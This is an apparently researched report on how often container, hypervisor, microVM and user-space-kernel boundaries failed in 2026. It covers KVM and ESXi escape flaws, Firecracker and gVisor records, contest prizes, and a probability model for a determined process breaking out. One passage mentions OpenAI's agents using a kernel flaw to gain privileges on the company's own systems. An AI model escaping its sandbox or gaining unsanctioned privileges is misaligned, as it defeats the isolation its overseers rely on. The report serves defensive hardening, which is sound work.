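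After Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia appeared within about two weeks, Red Hat, which sells container software, argued that patching individual flaws was no longer enough and that owners should build systems that can withstand the next variant. For a shared kernel, that means removing unused modules and keeping filters and mandatory access control switched on. These measures take little effort and stopped most of the flaws in Google's 2026 bulletins.

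It is harder to say how much each measure improves safety. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of AI agents and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared test. Google's bulletins partly fill this gap, but they cover only Google's systems and reflect its own judgements.

The security centre's advice to put the container inside a virtual machine makes sense because the container adds protection, even though the virtual machine is the stronger barrier. A program in a filtered container would usually have to defeat the virtual machine's kernel before it could make full use of that machine's devices and attack the hypervisor. A determined process will eventually escape the container, but the container removes many of the easy methods, and a failed attempt may crash the virtual machine and alert its owner.

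## How often do virtual machines fail?

The guest is everything that runs inside a virtual machine, including its own kernel. When a program in the guest opens a file, the guest kernel, not the host kernel, checks its permissions. To reach the host, an attacker in the guest must therefore get past the hypervisor.

### How the processor confines a guest

Software alone can imitate a whole computer, but slowly. Hardware virtualization is a set of processor features that let a guest run directly on the processor while the hypervisor keeps control.

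One of these features separates memory. Without a virtual machine, the kernel's page tables translate the addresses a process uses into locations in the machine's memory. In a virtual machine, the processor translates the locations in the guest kernel's page tables again, using a second set of tables that the hypervisor keeps for each virtual machine, as *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) explains. Even an attacker who controls the guest kernel has no address for memory that the hypervisor has left out of those tables.

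The hypervisor also sets which instructions a guest may not carry out alone. When the guest reaches one, the processor pauses the guest and passes control to the hypervisor, which handles the instruction and resumes the guest. Devices often work this way too. The guest's drivers send commands to a disk or network card that does not exist, and software on the host imitates the response. On Linux, KVM in the host's kernel usually does the hypervisor's core work, and a separate program called QEMU imitates most of the devices.

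An attacker can therefore look for mistakes in the core or in the imitated devices. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, cites mistakes in QEMU's imitations of two decades-old devices, a Cirrus graphics card and an NE2000 network card. The survey also calls the hypervisor a single point of failure, because an escape from one virtual machine can expose all the others on the same host.

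### Why an escape usually takes two flaws

A program under an ordinary account in the guest has little direct contact with the hypervisor. The guest kernel controls the page tables and sends commands to the devices, so the program normally has to become root in the guest before it can attack the hypervisor or the device software. It then needs a separate flaw in one of them.

An attacker often starts with root inside the virtual machine and can skip the first step. Customers who rent a virtual machine from a public cloud get root in it by default, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*. An AI agent also starts with root if its owner lets it install software as root.

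Some flaws let an attacker reach the host without first gaining higher privileges in the guest. OffSeq's *ZDI-26-332* describes a 2026 flaw in QEMU's virtual graphics device that lets a low-privilege program in the guest run code on the host.

The two steps are also less independent if the host and guest run the same distribution. One Red Hat kernel update, *RHSA 2026:43826* (2026), fixed both the KVM escape Januscape and CVE-2026-53362, which OpenAI's agents had used to gain privileges on the company's own systems. An owner who delayed that update on both host and guests left both barriers weak.

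### Three KVM escapes in one summer

Between June and August 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed three flaws that let a guest take over a KVM host.

| | ITScape | Januscape | Zapscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2026-46316 | CVE-2026-53359 | CVE-2026-64561 |
| Public in 2026 | 10 June | 6 July | 4 August |
| Processors | 64-bit Arm | Intel and AMD | Intel and AMD |
| Hidden for | About 2 years | 16 years | About 6 years in harmful form |
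| Needed in the guest | Root | Root | Kernel privileges |
| Needs nested virtualization | No | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrated | Commands on the host as root | Host crash in public, full escape for a Google prize | Commands on the host as root, on an emulated processor |
| Withheld | Unclear | The full exploit | No version for real cloud hosts released |
| Kernel fix | In a test version of Linux 7.1 | Stable kernels, 4 July | Main source code, 21 July |

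ITScape is a vulnerability in KVM's emulated interrupt controller, which notifies an Arm processor when a device needs attention. Kim published it in *ITScape* (2026) after an embargo agreed with the linux-distros mailing list ended, and described it as the first publicly known exploit research on escaping from KVM on Arm.

OffSeq lists Linux 6.10, from July 2024, as the first affected version. This is consistent with Debian's *CVE-2026-46316*, which records that the 6.1 kernel in Debian 12 never contained the flawed code and that Debian 13 received a fix. Version numbers don't reliably show whether a Red Hat system is affected, because Red Hat adds newer code to older kernels. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 is based on Linux 5.14 but still needed the fix, according to CIQ's *Mitigating ITScape (CVE-2026-46316 and CVE-2026-46317) on Rocky Linux 9 and 10 (arm64)*. CIQ adds that Red Hat had not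 yet fixed a related flaw, CVE-2026-46317.

Januscape affects more machines and is much older. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) traces it to kernel 2.6.36, released in 2010. Exploiting it requires nested virtualization, which lets a customer run virtual machines inside a virtual machine. The processor normally handles the second translation of addresses, but for nested guests KVM does part of this work in older software, which contains the flaw. The developers had already fixed one mistake there, but Debian's *CVE-2026-53359* explains that the fix left a similar hole, Januscape.

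The public code for Januscape crashes the host but does not take it over. Ubuntu's *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) states only that "some reports claim that a full exploit exists". Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) provides better evidence, reporting that Google paid $250,000 for the flaw, the amount its KVM prize programme reserves for a full escape.

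Zapscape is in the same part of KVM as Januscape and also needs nested virtualization (The Hacker News, 2026). The mistake dates from 2008, but it became dangerous only after a change in Linux 5.9, in 2020, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-64561*. Kim's demonstration escaped from the guest to the host, but it ran on a processor that QEMU emulated in software, according to a comment in Red Hat's bug tracker (2026). Kim said that it was not yet a ready-made attack on a cloud. The demonstration shows that the flaw can give root on the host, but not how reliably it would do so on real hardware.

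Red Hat's summaries understate both Zapscape and ITScape, each of which Kim had used to run commands on the host as root. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* lists ITScape's primary impact as instability or denial of service, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* mentions only those two effects for Zapscape.

Fixes for the three flaws reached owners unevenly. The stable kernels had the Januscape fix two days before the disclosure, but Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned that every current version of Talos, a Linux distribution for container hosts, was still vulnerable. On 11 July, Arnold listed the fix as pending for all seven Ubuntu releases he covered. Debian fixed Zapscape in version 13, but its tracker still listed versions 11 and 12 as vulnerable.

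Owners could block Januscape and Zapscape immediately by turning off nested virtualization, which most customers don't need. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* notes that it is off by default in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7. Arnold cautions that turning it off can disrupt customers who need it. Turning it off doesn't block ITScape, which doesn't require nested virtualization.

Januscape also threatens the user boundary on a host with no virtual machines. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*, an ordinary user can exploit it to become root on distributions that let everyone use KVM, such as Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Ubuntu restricts KVM to root and members of one group by default. Adding a hypervisor gives local users more kernel code to attack, so an owner who does not run virtual machines is safer without one.

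As of 8 July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison knew of no attacks with Januscape. That was only two days after the disclosure.

### VMware flaws that attackers used first

VMware's ESXi, a hypervisor that many companies run in their own data centres, has a worse record of real attacks. *VMSA-2025-0004* (March 2025), an advisory from VMware's owner, Broadcom, disclosed three flaws that attackers were apparently already exploiting. One let someone with administrator rights in a guest run code in the VMX process, the program on the host that runs that guest. ESXi confines this process, so the attacker needed a second flaw to get from there to the hypervisor's kernel. The third flaw leaked memory from the VMX process. A program that started under an ordinary account in the guest would have had to gain administrator rights there, take control of the VMX process, and then break out of it into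 the kernel.

SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure* (2026) describes attack tools analysed by the security company Huntress. Dates in the files suggest that someone had built the exploit, which supported 155 builds of ESXi, by February 2024, 13 months before the fix. If the dates are right, attackers probably had a working escape for over a year without it appearing in any public count.

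Attacks continued after the fix. The intrusion in which Huntress found the tools took place nine months later, in December 2025, and probably involved ransomware. The intruders came in through a compromised VPN device and already had an account that controlled the company's Windows network, so they could easily get administrator rights in a guest. On 8 January 2026, ten months after the fix, more than 30,000 ESXi hosts reachable from the internet may still have been vulnerable. Arete, a company that responds to break-ins, reports that ransomware groups are using one of the three flaws. These groups have a strong reason to attack hypervisors because one host may run many of a company's servers.

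ESXi failed publicly again on 16 May 2026, when Nguyen Hoang Thach of STAR Labs used a flaw in a virtual network card to escape from a guest at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. VMware (2026) released the fix on 29 July, 74 days later. Contestants report the flaws they use to the vendor privately, so this delay was less dangerous than it would have been after a public exploit.

Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, and Xen, an open-source one long used in cloud services, have fewer demonstrated escapes on record, but both have had serious flaws. In May 2021, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Hyper-V's virtual network switch that could let a guest run code on the host. In October 2015, Xen's developers fixed one that let the administrators of some guests take control of the whole machine. These cases are too old and too few to give a rate for 2026.

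### What do the prizes measure?

Contest prizes give a rough idea of how hard the organisers think each attack is. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, offered these amounts to the first winner in May 2026:

| Target at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | Prize |
|---|---|
| Root on Red Hat Enterprise Linux | $20,000 |
| Privilege escalation on Windows 11 | $30,000 |
| Escape from KVM | $50,000 |
| Privilege escalation on macOS | $60,000 |
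| Escape from a Docker or containerd container | $60,000 |
| Escape from Firecracker, a microVM program | $100,000 |
| Escape from VMware ESXi | $150,000 |
| Escape from Hyper-V | $250,000 |

Escapes from full virtual machines pay 2.5 to 12.5 times as much as exploits that gain root on Linux. The ranking of the payouts broadly fits the other evidence, but some amounts don't seem to reflect difficulty. For example, a container escape pays more than a KVM escape, even though a container shares the host's kernel and a KVM guest has its own.

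Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) announced kvmCTF, a programme that pays $250,000 for a full escape from KVM, five times Pwn2Own's prize for the same attack. It also pays for partial results, from $10,000 for a limited ability to read the host's memory to $100,000 for the ability to write anywhere in it. The prize for a full escape is about 12 times Google's $21,337 base prize for a Linux root exploit, but less than three times the root exploit prize with all bonuses included.

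Prizes depend on who is paying and why. Google relies on KVM for its cloud, so it has a strong reason to outbid other buyers. The Firecracker prize rose without Firecracker becoming harder to attack. Childs (2026), in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, explains that the organisers could raise it because Amazon's cloud business co-sponsored the contest.

The amounts paid also depend on luck. Contestants draw lots for the order in which they compete, and later winners in a category get less. Kim earned $5,000 at the contest for becoming root on Red Hat's system because he won in the fourth round. The first winner received $20,000 for the same task.

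Contest results are an incomplete record too. Google's programme accepts only zero-days in KVM itself, and Techzine notes that it excludes flaws in QEMU, so an escape through an emulated device would not count. Pwn2Own also excludes some devices, including 3D graphics acceleration, and in 2026 it turned entrants away because it was full. According to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026), one rejected group had 86 flaws ready in products that included KVM, though a flaw is not necessarily an escape.

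### Leaks through a shared processor

A guest can sometimes read data from the host without taking control of anything. Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work leaves traces that a program can measure. When a guest and the host share a processor, the guest may be able to influence the host's predictions and learn something about the host's memory.

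In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated an attack called VMScape. According to their abstract, reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering, a malicious KVM guest could read memory from an unmodified QEMU process on an AMD Zen 4 host at 32 bytes per second. Copying a gigabyte at that rate would take about a year, but disk encryption keys are small. SC Media reports that the attack could expose them within 128 seconds, or in less than 13 minutes including preparation.

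The attack succeeded in 43% of attempts. If attempts are independent, a process that tried three times would have a more than 80% chance of succeeding at least once, and the three attempts would take about 40 minutes.

VMScape lets a guest read part of the host's memory, but it is not a virtual machine escape because the guest cannot run commands on the host or change its files. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* explains that existing defences protected KVM and the rest of the host's kernel, but not QEMU, which runs outside the kernel. The damage depends on what the guest finds. A disk key or password may let an attacker into another system without using another flaw.

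Linux's fix clears the processor's record of past guesses after a guest stops running and before a program such as QEMU resumes. This slows down guests that frequently use emulated devices. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing measures can address the problem on its processors, and that its engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them. Owners can avoid this kind of leak altogether by giving an untrusted guest its own processor, which costs more.

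### Four escapes and about 40 root exploits

From late April to early December 2026, the public record has four demonstrated escapes from widely used hypervisors: the one from ESXi and Kim's three from KVM. That is about one every eight weeks. Over the same period, the record has 36 to 40 Linux flaws with a demonstrated root exploit, or 37 to 41 counting CVE-2026-53362, so root exploits outnumbered escapes by nine or ten to one. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) notes that CVE-2026-53362 also let a local user in a container become root on the host.

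No single host was exposed to all four. An Intel or AMD machine running KVM was exposed to two of them if its owner allowed nested virtualization, and to none otherwise. By contrast, an ordinary Linux machine was exposed to several root exploits even without rarely used modules.

The number of known escapes depends as much on who was looking as on the hypervisors themselves. One person found all three KVM flaws, and without his work that summer, the list would have only ESXi. Januscape went unnoticed for 16 years in a hypervisor that major clouds use, which suggests that few people had examined that code closely. Attacking a hypervisor also takes more preparation, since researchers need a host they can crash and a good knowledge of the processor. OpenAI's run in November, which found 948 ways to become root on Linux, searched for local privilege escalation and not for escapes.

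Less searching probably doesn't explain the whole gap between escapes and root exploits. OpenAI's one run found about 25 times as many root exploits as the public record contained. If the four published escapes were also one in 25 of those that exist, there would be about 100 escapes, and root exploits would still be nine or ten times as common. To close the gap, these hypervisors would need to contain roughly 1,000 usable escapes, of which only about one in 250 had been published. That seems unlikely, because a hypervisor exposes far less code to a guest than a kernel exposes to an ordinary user, but nobody has searched these hypervisors thoroughly enough to rule it out.

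Pwn2Own offers a fairer comparison, since contestants could choose either kind of target and prepare for the same date. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) and Childs's report on the first day show that contestants gained higher privileges four times on Windows and three times on Linux over the first and third days. On those days, they attempted two virtual machine escapes, both against ESXi, and one succeeded. The first prize for ESXi was five times the one for Windows and more than seven times the one for Linux. Contestants could win more for escapes but still brought mostly privilege escalations, so lack of interest probably doesn't fully explain why escapes are rarer.

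## Do microVMs and user-space kernels hold better?

General-purpose virtual machine software emulates a lot of old hardware, most of which microVMs leave out. A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that does most of a kernel's work, so fewer requests reach the host's real kernel.

### A virtual machine with almost no devices

AWS's open-source Firecracker is the best-known microVM program. It replaces QEMU as the virtual machine monitor, the program that emulates a guest's devices, and like QEMU it relies on KVM.

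*Firecracker* (2020), a summary of the designers' research paper, puts the monitor at about 50,000 lines of Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. QEMU has well over a million lines, mostly in C, which does not. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) gives Firecracker's size as 85,000 lines, so it has apparently grown by about 70% in six years, though the two counts may not cover the same files.

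Firecracker is small because its designers left out most devices. As AWS described the original design, a guest had a virtual network card, a virtual disk and a keyboard with one button, which reset the machine. QEMU can imitate dozens of devices, including USB, video and audio hardware. Firecracker also uses Linux's code for disk access, scheduling and virtual networks. That keeps Firecracker small, but makes its safety depend on those parts of the host's kernel.

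Andronchik and Lokhmakov gave the same small jobs to five products that run code written by AI agents and recorded which system calls each product sent to the host's kernel. One built on Firecracker used 13 different system calls, while one built on ordinary containers used 57 to 62. Firecracker's filter allows at most 55, compared with 361 in Docker's current default filter.

### What the jailer adds

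Firecracker comes with a program called the jailer, which confines the monitor itself. According to a 2019 security notice on the oss-sec mailing list, an attacker who took over a monitor in the recommended setup would have an unprivileged account, a private view of files, processes and the network, a limited share of the processor, and only the system calls Firecracker allows.

After escaping the virtual machine, such an attacker controls only a local process in a tightly filtered container. To control the host, they would still need another flaw, such as one in the kernel code that those 55 system calls can reach.

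The jailer does much less against a flaw in KVM, because an attacker who takes control of the host's kernel can bypass it completely.

### Five CVEs since 2019

Radical Notion's *firecracker-microvm Vulnerabilities* reports five Firecracker CVEs since 2019. None is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws or has a known public exploit.

| CVE | Year | Possible damage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
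| CVE-2019-18960 | 2019 | Takeover of the monitor | Version 0.18.0 or 0.19.0 |
| CVE-2020-16843 | 2020 | A microVM's network freezes | Heavy incoming traffic |
| CVE-2020-27174 | 2020 | The monitor uses too much of the host's memory | Data sent to the serial console |
| CVE-2026-1386 | 2026 | Overwriting of any file on the host | An account on the host with access to the jailer's folders |
| CVE-2026-5747 | 2026 | A crash of the monitor, or possibly code running on the host | Root in the guest, an optional setting and at least one further condition |

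The two flaws from 2020 could disrupt a service but did not give attackers access to the host, according to *CVE-2020-16843* (2020) and *CVE-2020-27174* (2020) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute.

CVE-2026-1386, from January, is a flaw in the jailer. Andronchik and Lokhmakov class it as an escape, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1386* says the attacker must be a local user on the host who can write to folders prepared for the jailer, and the jailer must be running as root. A program confined inside a microVM has no such account on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) says the flaw did not affect AWS's own services because AWS restricts access to the host and the jailer's folder. This is plausible, since AWS recommended a similar restriction to owners who could not update.

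CVE-2026-5747, from April, is more serious because the attack starts inside the guest. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an attacker with root in the guest could crash the monitor and might be able to run code on the host. The flaw is in Firecracker's support for PCI, an alternative way for a guest to communicate with its virtual devices, which is off by default. Running code on the host also requires a further condition, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. A hosting company that enabled PCI for speed and let customers supply their own kernels could meet these conditions.

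AWS says the April flaw affected none of its services, but does not explain why. The NVD record repeats the description Amazon supplied, so it is not independent confirmation. AWS credits Anthropic with reporting the flaw but does not say whether an AI model found it.

The 2019 and April 2026 flaws both involved writing outside the intended area of memory, the kind of mistake Rust is meant to prevent. A monitor has to handle the guest's raw memory, and Rust's checks do not cover all such code. Rust probably reduces these mistakes, but it has not eliminated them.

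### Could the KVM escapes reach Firecracker?

An ordinary Linux root exploit run inside a microVM normally gives the attacker control of only the microVM's own kernel. A Hacker News post describes a test of Dirty Frag's public exploit in May 2026. The exploit gave an ordinary user root in a Docker container in under two seconds, but in a Firecracker microVM the damage stayed inside the guest. The container's filter did not stop the exploit, although Google found that Google's own filter blocked the same flaw.

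KVM flaws are a bigger threat because Firecracker uses the standard Linux KVM. Whether the three escapes of 2026 could affect a default Firecracker microVM depends on the processor and on what the host exposes to the guest.

| Escape | Could it reach a default Firecracker microVM? |
|---|---|
| ITScape | The flawed component was within reach on Arm hosts, from Firecracker 1.13.0 onwards |
| Januscape | Unsettled on Intel and AMD hosts, no on Arm |
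| Zapscape | Unsettled on Intel and AMD hosts, no on Arm |

The best evidence on ITScape comes from *When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026). Nanos found that Firecracker 1.12.1 and earlier did not contain the flawed component, while later versions gave it to every guest on an Arm host. QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor, another small monitor written in Rust, also exposed it, so a recent Firecracker on an Arm host was no better protected against ITScape than QEMU.

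Nanos works for a company that promotes urunc, a competing product that blocked the component, but he gives exact versions so others can check his claim. He reproduced the escape on a small Arm computer with one of the kernel's standard defences turned off, but does not report carrying it out from a Firecracker guest. The component was exposed by default, but nobody has publicly demonstrated the full attack through Firecracker.

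Firecracker's developers had added the component in version 1.13.0 to prepare for PCI, and the April flaw first appeared in the same version. PCI support had therefore brought two new weaknesses into a program whose main defence is having few features. An owner could avoid the April flaw by leaving PCI off, but that did not remove the component that ITScape attacked.

AWS published an Amazon Linux live patch for ITScape on 22 June, 12 days after the disclosure (*ALAS2023LIVEPATCH-2026-207*, 2026). But it is unclear whether any of AWS's own Firecracker services were exposed before they had a fix.

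Januscape and Zapscape both need nested virtualization, and VirtFusion's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* notes a further condition for Zapscape on Intel processors. The available advisories do not establish whether Firecracker offers nested virtualization to its guests by default.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested arrakis, a product built on Cloud Hypervisor, and found that an ordinary program in the guest could open KVM and get working replies from it. Arrakis therefore offered nested virtualization by default. They treated this as unusual among the five products, which suggests that the Firecracker-based one did not offer KVM to ordinary programs. But an attacker with root might be able to load a missing KVM driver, so the driver's absence does not prove that the guest was safe.

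### How gVisor answers system calls

gVisor, the user-space kernel that Google uses for its GKE Sandbox, puts a program written in Go between a container and the host's kernel. This program, called the Sentry, intercepts each system call and handles most of them itself, with its own versions of files, processes and network connections. When it needs something from the host, it makes a request of its own.

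An attacker who sends malformed input to a flawed kernel feature therefore usually reaches the Sentry's version of that feature, which does not share the flaw. Andronchik and Lokhmakov judge that Copy Fail mostly does not apply to gVisor for this reason. To reach the host's kernel, the attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry, whose filter allows 84 system calls, and then find a kernel flaw reachable through those calls.

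The record supports the design. None of the kernel flaws in Google's bulletins affected GKE Sandbox. In the two years to May 2026, gVisor had three CVEs, none of them an escape. Two came from weak random numbers, which in one case could reveal the machine's local network address. The third involved file permissions inside the sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found only one older flaw that they class as an escape, a 2018 gap in the filter that let a confined program rename files on the host.

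gVisor's CVE count runs well behind the code. For the four CVEs published since 2023, Google had released the fix between 165 and 458 days before the CVE appeared. Owners who installed every release were protected early, but flaws that Google fixed in 2026 may not appear in the public count until 2027.

gVisor also reveals somewhat more about the host than Firecracker does. Of 28 checks for information about the underlying machine, none succeeded in the Firecracker product and two did in gVisor, which gave away the host's total memory and its model name. Ten succeeded in the container product, including one that read the serial numbers of the host's disks.

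### Kata Containers and the code in between

Kata Containers runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines. They start and behave like ordinary containers but have a separate kernel. Operators can choose QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor or Firecracker as the virtual machine monitor. Kata's safety depends on that choice and on its own code, which connects the container, the guest and the host. At least three flaws in that code became public in 2026.

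The mildest vulnerability, CVE-2026-24834, let a user in a container become root in the surrounding virtual machine when Kata ran with Cloud Hypervisor. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers/Src/Runtime package* says the flaw was not thought to endanger the host.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026), published in August, describes a flaw in Kata that let an attacker with root in the guest become root on the host. In one of Kata's configurations, a host program that shared files with the guest ran as root, with its sandbox and system-call filter switched off. Firecracker's jailer exists to prevent this situation, in which a single mistake in a helper program gives an attacker the whole machine. Kata fixed the flaw in version 3.31.0.

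The third flaw let someone with permission to create containers escape to the host through settings that Kata allowed by default, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers package*. Like most flaws in container software, it mainly threatens shared clusters where customers create their own containers.

Edera's *CVE-2026-24834* argues that Kata trusts software inside the guest too much, and that a monitor should treat everything in the guest as hostile. Edera sells a competing system, but the August flaw supports its argument, because an attacker with root could bypass the guest's file-sharing software and communicate directly with the helper on the host.

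### What does stronger isolation cost?

AWS says Firecracker starts a microVM in under 125 milliseconds, which is fast enough to create a new one for each job and delete it afterwards. For some owners, limited hardware support is a bigger drawback than startup time. Firecracker does not support graphics processors or other accelerators and cannot give a guest direct access to hardware, so it does not suit many AI workloads. It also boots only fairly recent Linux kernels built with particular options.

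gVisor's main cost falls on programs that make many system calls, because each one takes a detour through the Sentry. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran a small data-analysis job 100 times. The ordinary container made about 908,000 calls to the host's kernel, and gVisor about 1.3 million, or 43% more. Firecracker made only about 17,000, because the guest's own kernel handled the rest. These are counts, not running times, but they show where gVisor does extra work. A program that mostly calculates makes few system calls and should lose much less.

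Kata's overhead depends on which virtual machine monitor it uses, and each virtual machine needs memory for its own kernel. Safer settings can also reduce speed. For example, AWS warns that turning off PCI to avoid the April flaw may slow a guest's disk and network traffic.

MicroVMs are also harder to use on rented machines. A customer whose server is a virtual machine usually needs nested virtualization to run Firecracker, and many hosts never allowed it or disabled it after the KVM escapes. *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer*, an iximiuz Labs lesson on hardening Firecracker, is unavailable because the site disabled nested virtualization for safety.

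### What does a short list of flaws prove?

Firecracker's list of CVEs is short partly because the program is small. In the two years to May 2026, it had two CVEs in about 85,000 lines of code, while runc, the program that starts ordinary containers, had four in about 310,000. Per line, Firecracker had nearly twice as many. These counts are too small to show that its code is worse, but they also give no sign that it has unusually few mistakes for its size.

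The list of known flaws also depends on who is looking for them. Firecracker had no CVEs between October 2020 and January 2026, then two in 74 days. Cloud Hypervisor published two serious flaws within three months in early 2026. One was in its virtual disk and, according to the project's advisory, could lead to a full escape in the default configuration. Both programs probably contained undiscovered flaws in earlier years, when fewer were reported.

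Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written a fuzzer for the flawed disk code, but their automated checks only compiled it and did not run it. An outside security researcher found the flaw by hand. Firecracker's public code includes no fuzzer, although AWS probably tests it privately. gVisor has continuous public fuzzing, so its lack of recent escapes is somewhat better evidence that it holds.

The microVM library libkrun has no CVEs, but its record is the least informative. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing or academic study of it, and refused to rank it on its record. Its lack of CVEs is a poor reason to choose it because, as far as anyone can tell, nobody has searched it for vulnerabilities.

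Public vulnerability records are harder to apply when providers don't reveal what they run. Outsiders cannot inspect AWS's Firecracker systems, so they have to rely on AWS's statements about which services a flaw affected. The company behind e2b, the Firecracker product in the tests, does not disclose which version its cloud service uses. In May 2026, the default build for customers who ran e2b themselves still predated the April fix, though it would be vulnerable only if PCI was enabled.

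A public fix protects users only if the product adopts it. In May 2026 arrakis still used a version of Cloud Hypervisor from early 2025, and had missed 12 releases, including the fixes for both of 2025's serious flaws. The container product in the same tests had current patches for runc. Arrakis used a stronger kind of boundary, but its users were exposed to known flaws that its developers could have fixed by changing a version number.

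Firecracker has gone about seven years without a published escape through its own code, which is some evidence of its safety. If such escapes were published at random at a steady rate of one every two years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 3%. This suggests that published escapes are less frequent than that, but it doesn't show how many flaws exist. An AI search of Firecracker, gVisor and KVM on the scale of OpenAI's November run on Linux would reveal much more about their safety than several more years with few CVEs.

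## How likely is each boundary to fail while a determined process runs inside it?

The chance that a determined local process breaks out depends on how often exploits become public, how many of them work on its machine and how long each stays usable. The estimates below combine these three quantities in a short formula. They cover only Linux, because Windows and macOS have no comparable count of public exploits. The public data is good enough to estimate the chance for ordinary Linux accounts and, more roughly, for containers, but it gives little more than an upper limit for virtual machines and microVMs.

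### From a count to a probability

Let r be the number of exploits that become public per day, p the share of them that work on a given setup, and w the mean exposure window in days. On average, r·p·w exploits are usable against that setup at any moment. Similarly, if ten customers enter a shop every hour and each stays for half an hour, there are five customers in the shop on average.

If exploits appear independently of one another, the number open at a random moment follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many unrelated events occur together. In that distribution, the chance of finding none is exp(−m), where m is the average and exp means a power of the constant e, about 2.718. The chance of finding at least one usable exploit is therefore:

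1 − exp(−r·p·w)

A process that stays for T days can use any exploit that is open when it arrives, which is r·p·w on average. It can also use any that appear during its stay, which adds r·p·T. The chance of at least one over the whole stay is:

1 − exp(−r·p·(T + w))

Both formulas assume that new exploits appear at a steady rate, that the process can get each one the day it appears, and that nobody stops the process in time. The assumption about speed is plausible. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut software in which an attacker with hundreds of AI agents was running code on a victim's system in under four hours.

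The second formula counts every exploit that appears during the stay, even one that is usable for only a minute. If the fix was already running when the exploit came out, the exploit was never usable, so the count has to exclude it. With a window of zero days, it would still be counted.

The window must also be a mean, not a median. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models patching as an exponential curve in which owners install half of all patches within about 100 days. The mean delay on that curve is 144 days, because a minority of machines stay unpatched for a very long time. Using the median would understate the risk by nearly a third.

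### Eight exploits in 193 days

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's tracker had eight entries for becoming root from a local account on 12 July 2026. Spread over the 193 days since 1 January, that makes r about 0.041, or one exploit every 24 days. If every exploit works on the machine, the chance that at least one is open at a random moment is:

| Mean exposure window | Counting from 1 January | Counting from 29 April |
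|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 25% | 53% |
| 14 days | 44% | 78% |
| 30 days | 71% | 96% |

Now suppose that only half of the exploits work, the owner takes 14 days on average to get a fix running, and the process stays for 30 days. The process will have an average of 0.91 usable exploits during its stay, and about a 60% chance of having at least one.

Counting from 1 January probably understates the rate, since the tracker has nothing from before Copy Fail became public on 29 April. Starting on 29 April probably overstates it, because the exploit that day guarantees a count of at least one. Leaving out Copy Fail lowers the 14-day figure from 78% to 73%.

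### The rest of 2026

The longer list of Linux flaws had 36 to 40 with a demonstrated local root exploit between 29 April and early December. Two more belong on it. *CVE-2026-64531* (Gayathri G, 2026) describes OVSwrap, a 13-year-old flaw in the kernel's support for virtual network switches, which had a public exploit by August. Daily Security Review's *Exploit Published for Linux Kernel nf_tables CVE-2026-23111* reports that the company Exodus Intelligence released an exploit in June for the single-character flaw that Debian had fixed long before. The exploit worked more than 99% of the time on several distributions.

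These bring the total to between 38 and 42, or one fewer if OVSwrap was also in September's big batch, which had a flaw in the same component. They also raise the number of separate dates on which something came out to about 15. The period is 221 days, and the figures below assume a 14-day window.

| What counts as an exploit | Number | Chance at a random moment | Chance over a 30-day stay |
|---|---|---|---|
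| Every flaw, all of them working | 38 to 42 | 91–93% | Over 99% |
| Every release date, all of them working | 15 | 61% | 95% |
| Every release date, half of them working | 15 | 38% | 78% |
| Only the flaws with the widest reach | 5 | 27% | 63% |
| Widest reach, and no fix widely installed at release | 3 or 4 | 17–22% | 45–55% |

The first row is too pessimistic, because it treats September's big batch as some 20 separate opportunities.

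The value of p depends on both the exploit and the machine. Schneier notes in *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* that the Copy Fail exploit ran unchanged on most major distributions, so p was close to 1 there. A process would have had to adapt Manizada's September exploits to its own kernel build, and other exploits need a module that many machines lack. One half is a guess that allows for these differences, and nobody has measured p.

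The last row is for an owner who installs every routine update and restarts promptly. It excludes Bad Epoll, because the final fix came ten weeks before the exploit became widely known. Most of September's flaws would also have posed little risk to this owner. Martinet (2026), replying to Nebula Security's announcement on a security mailing list, pointed out that the company had waited and that most stable kernels already had nearly all the fixes. But Antipov found that three days later, one of the flaws was still unfixed in several older long-term versions, and another in some old Ubuntu builds.

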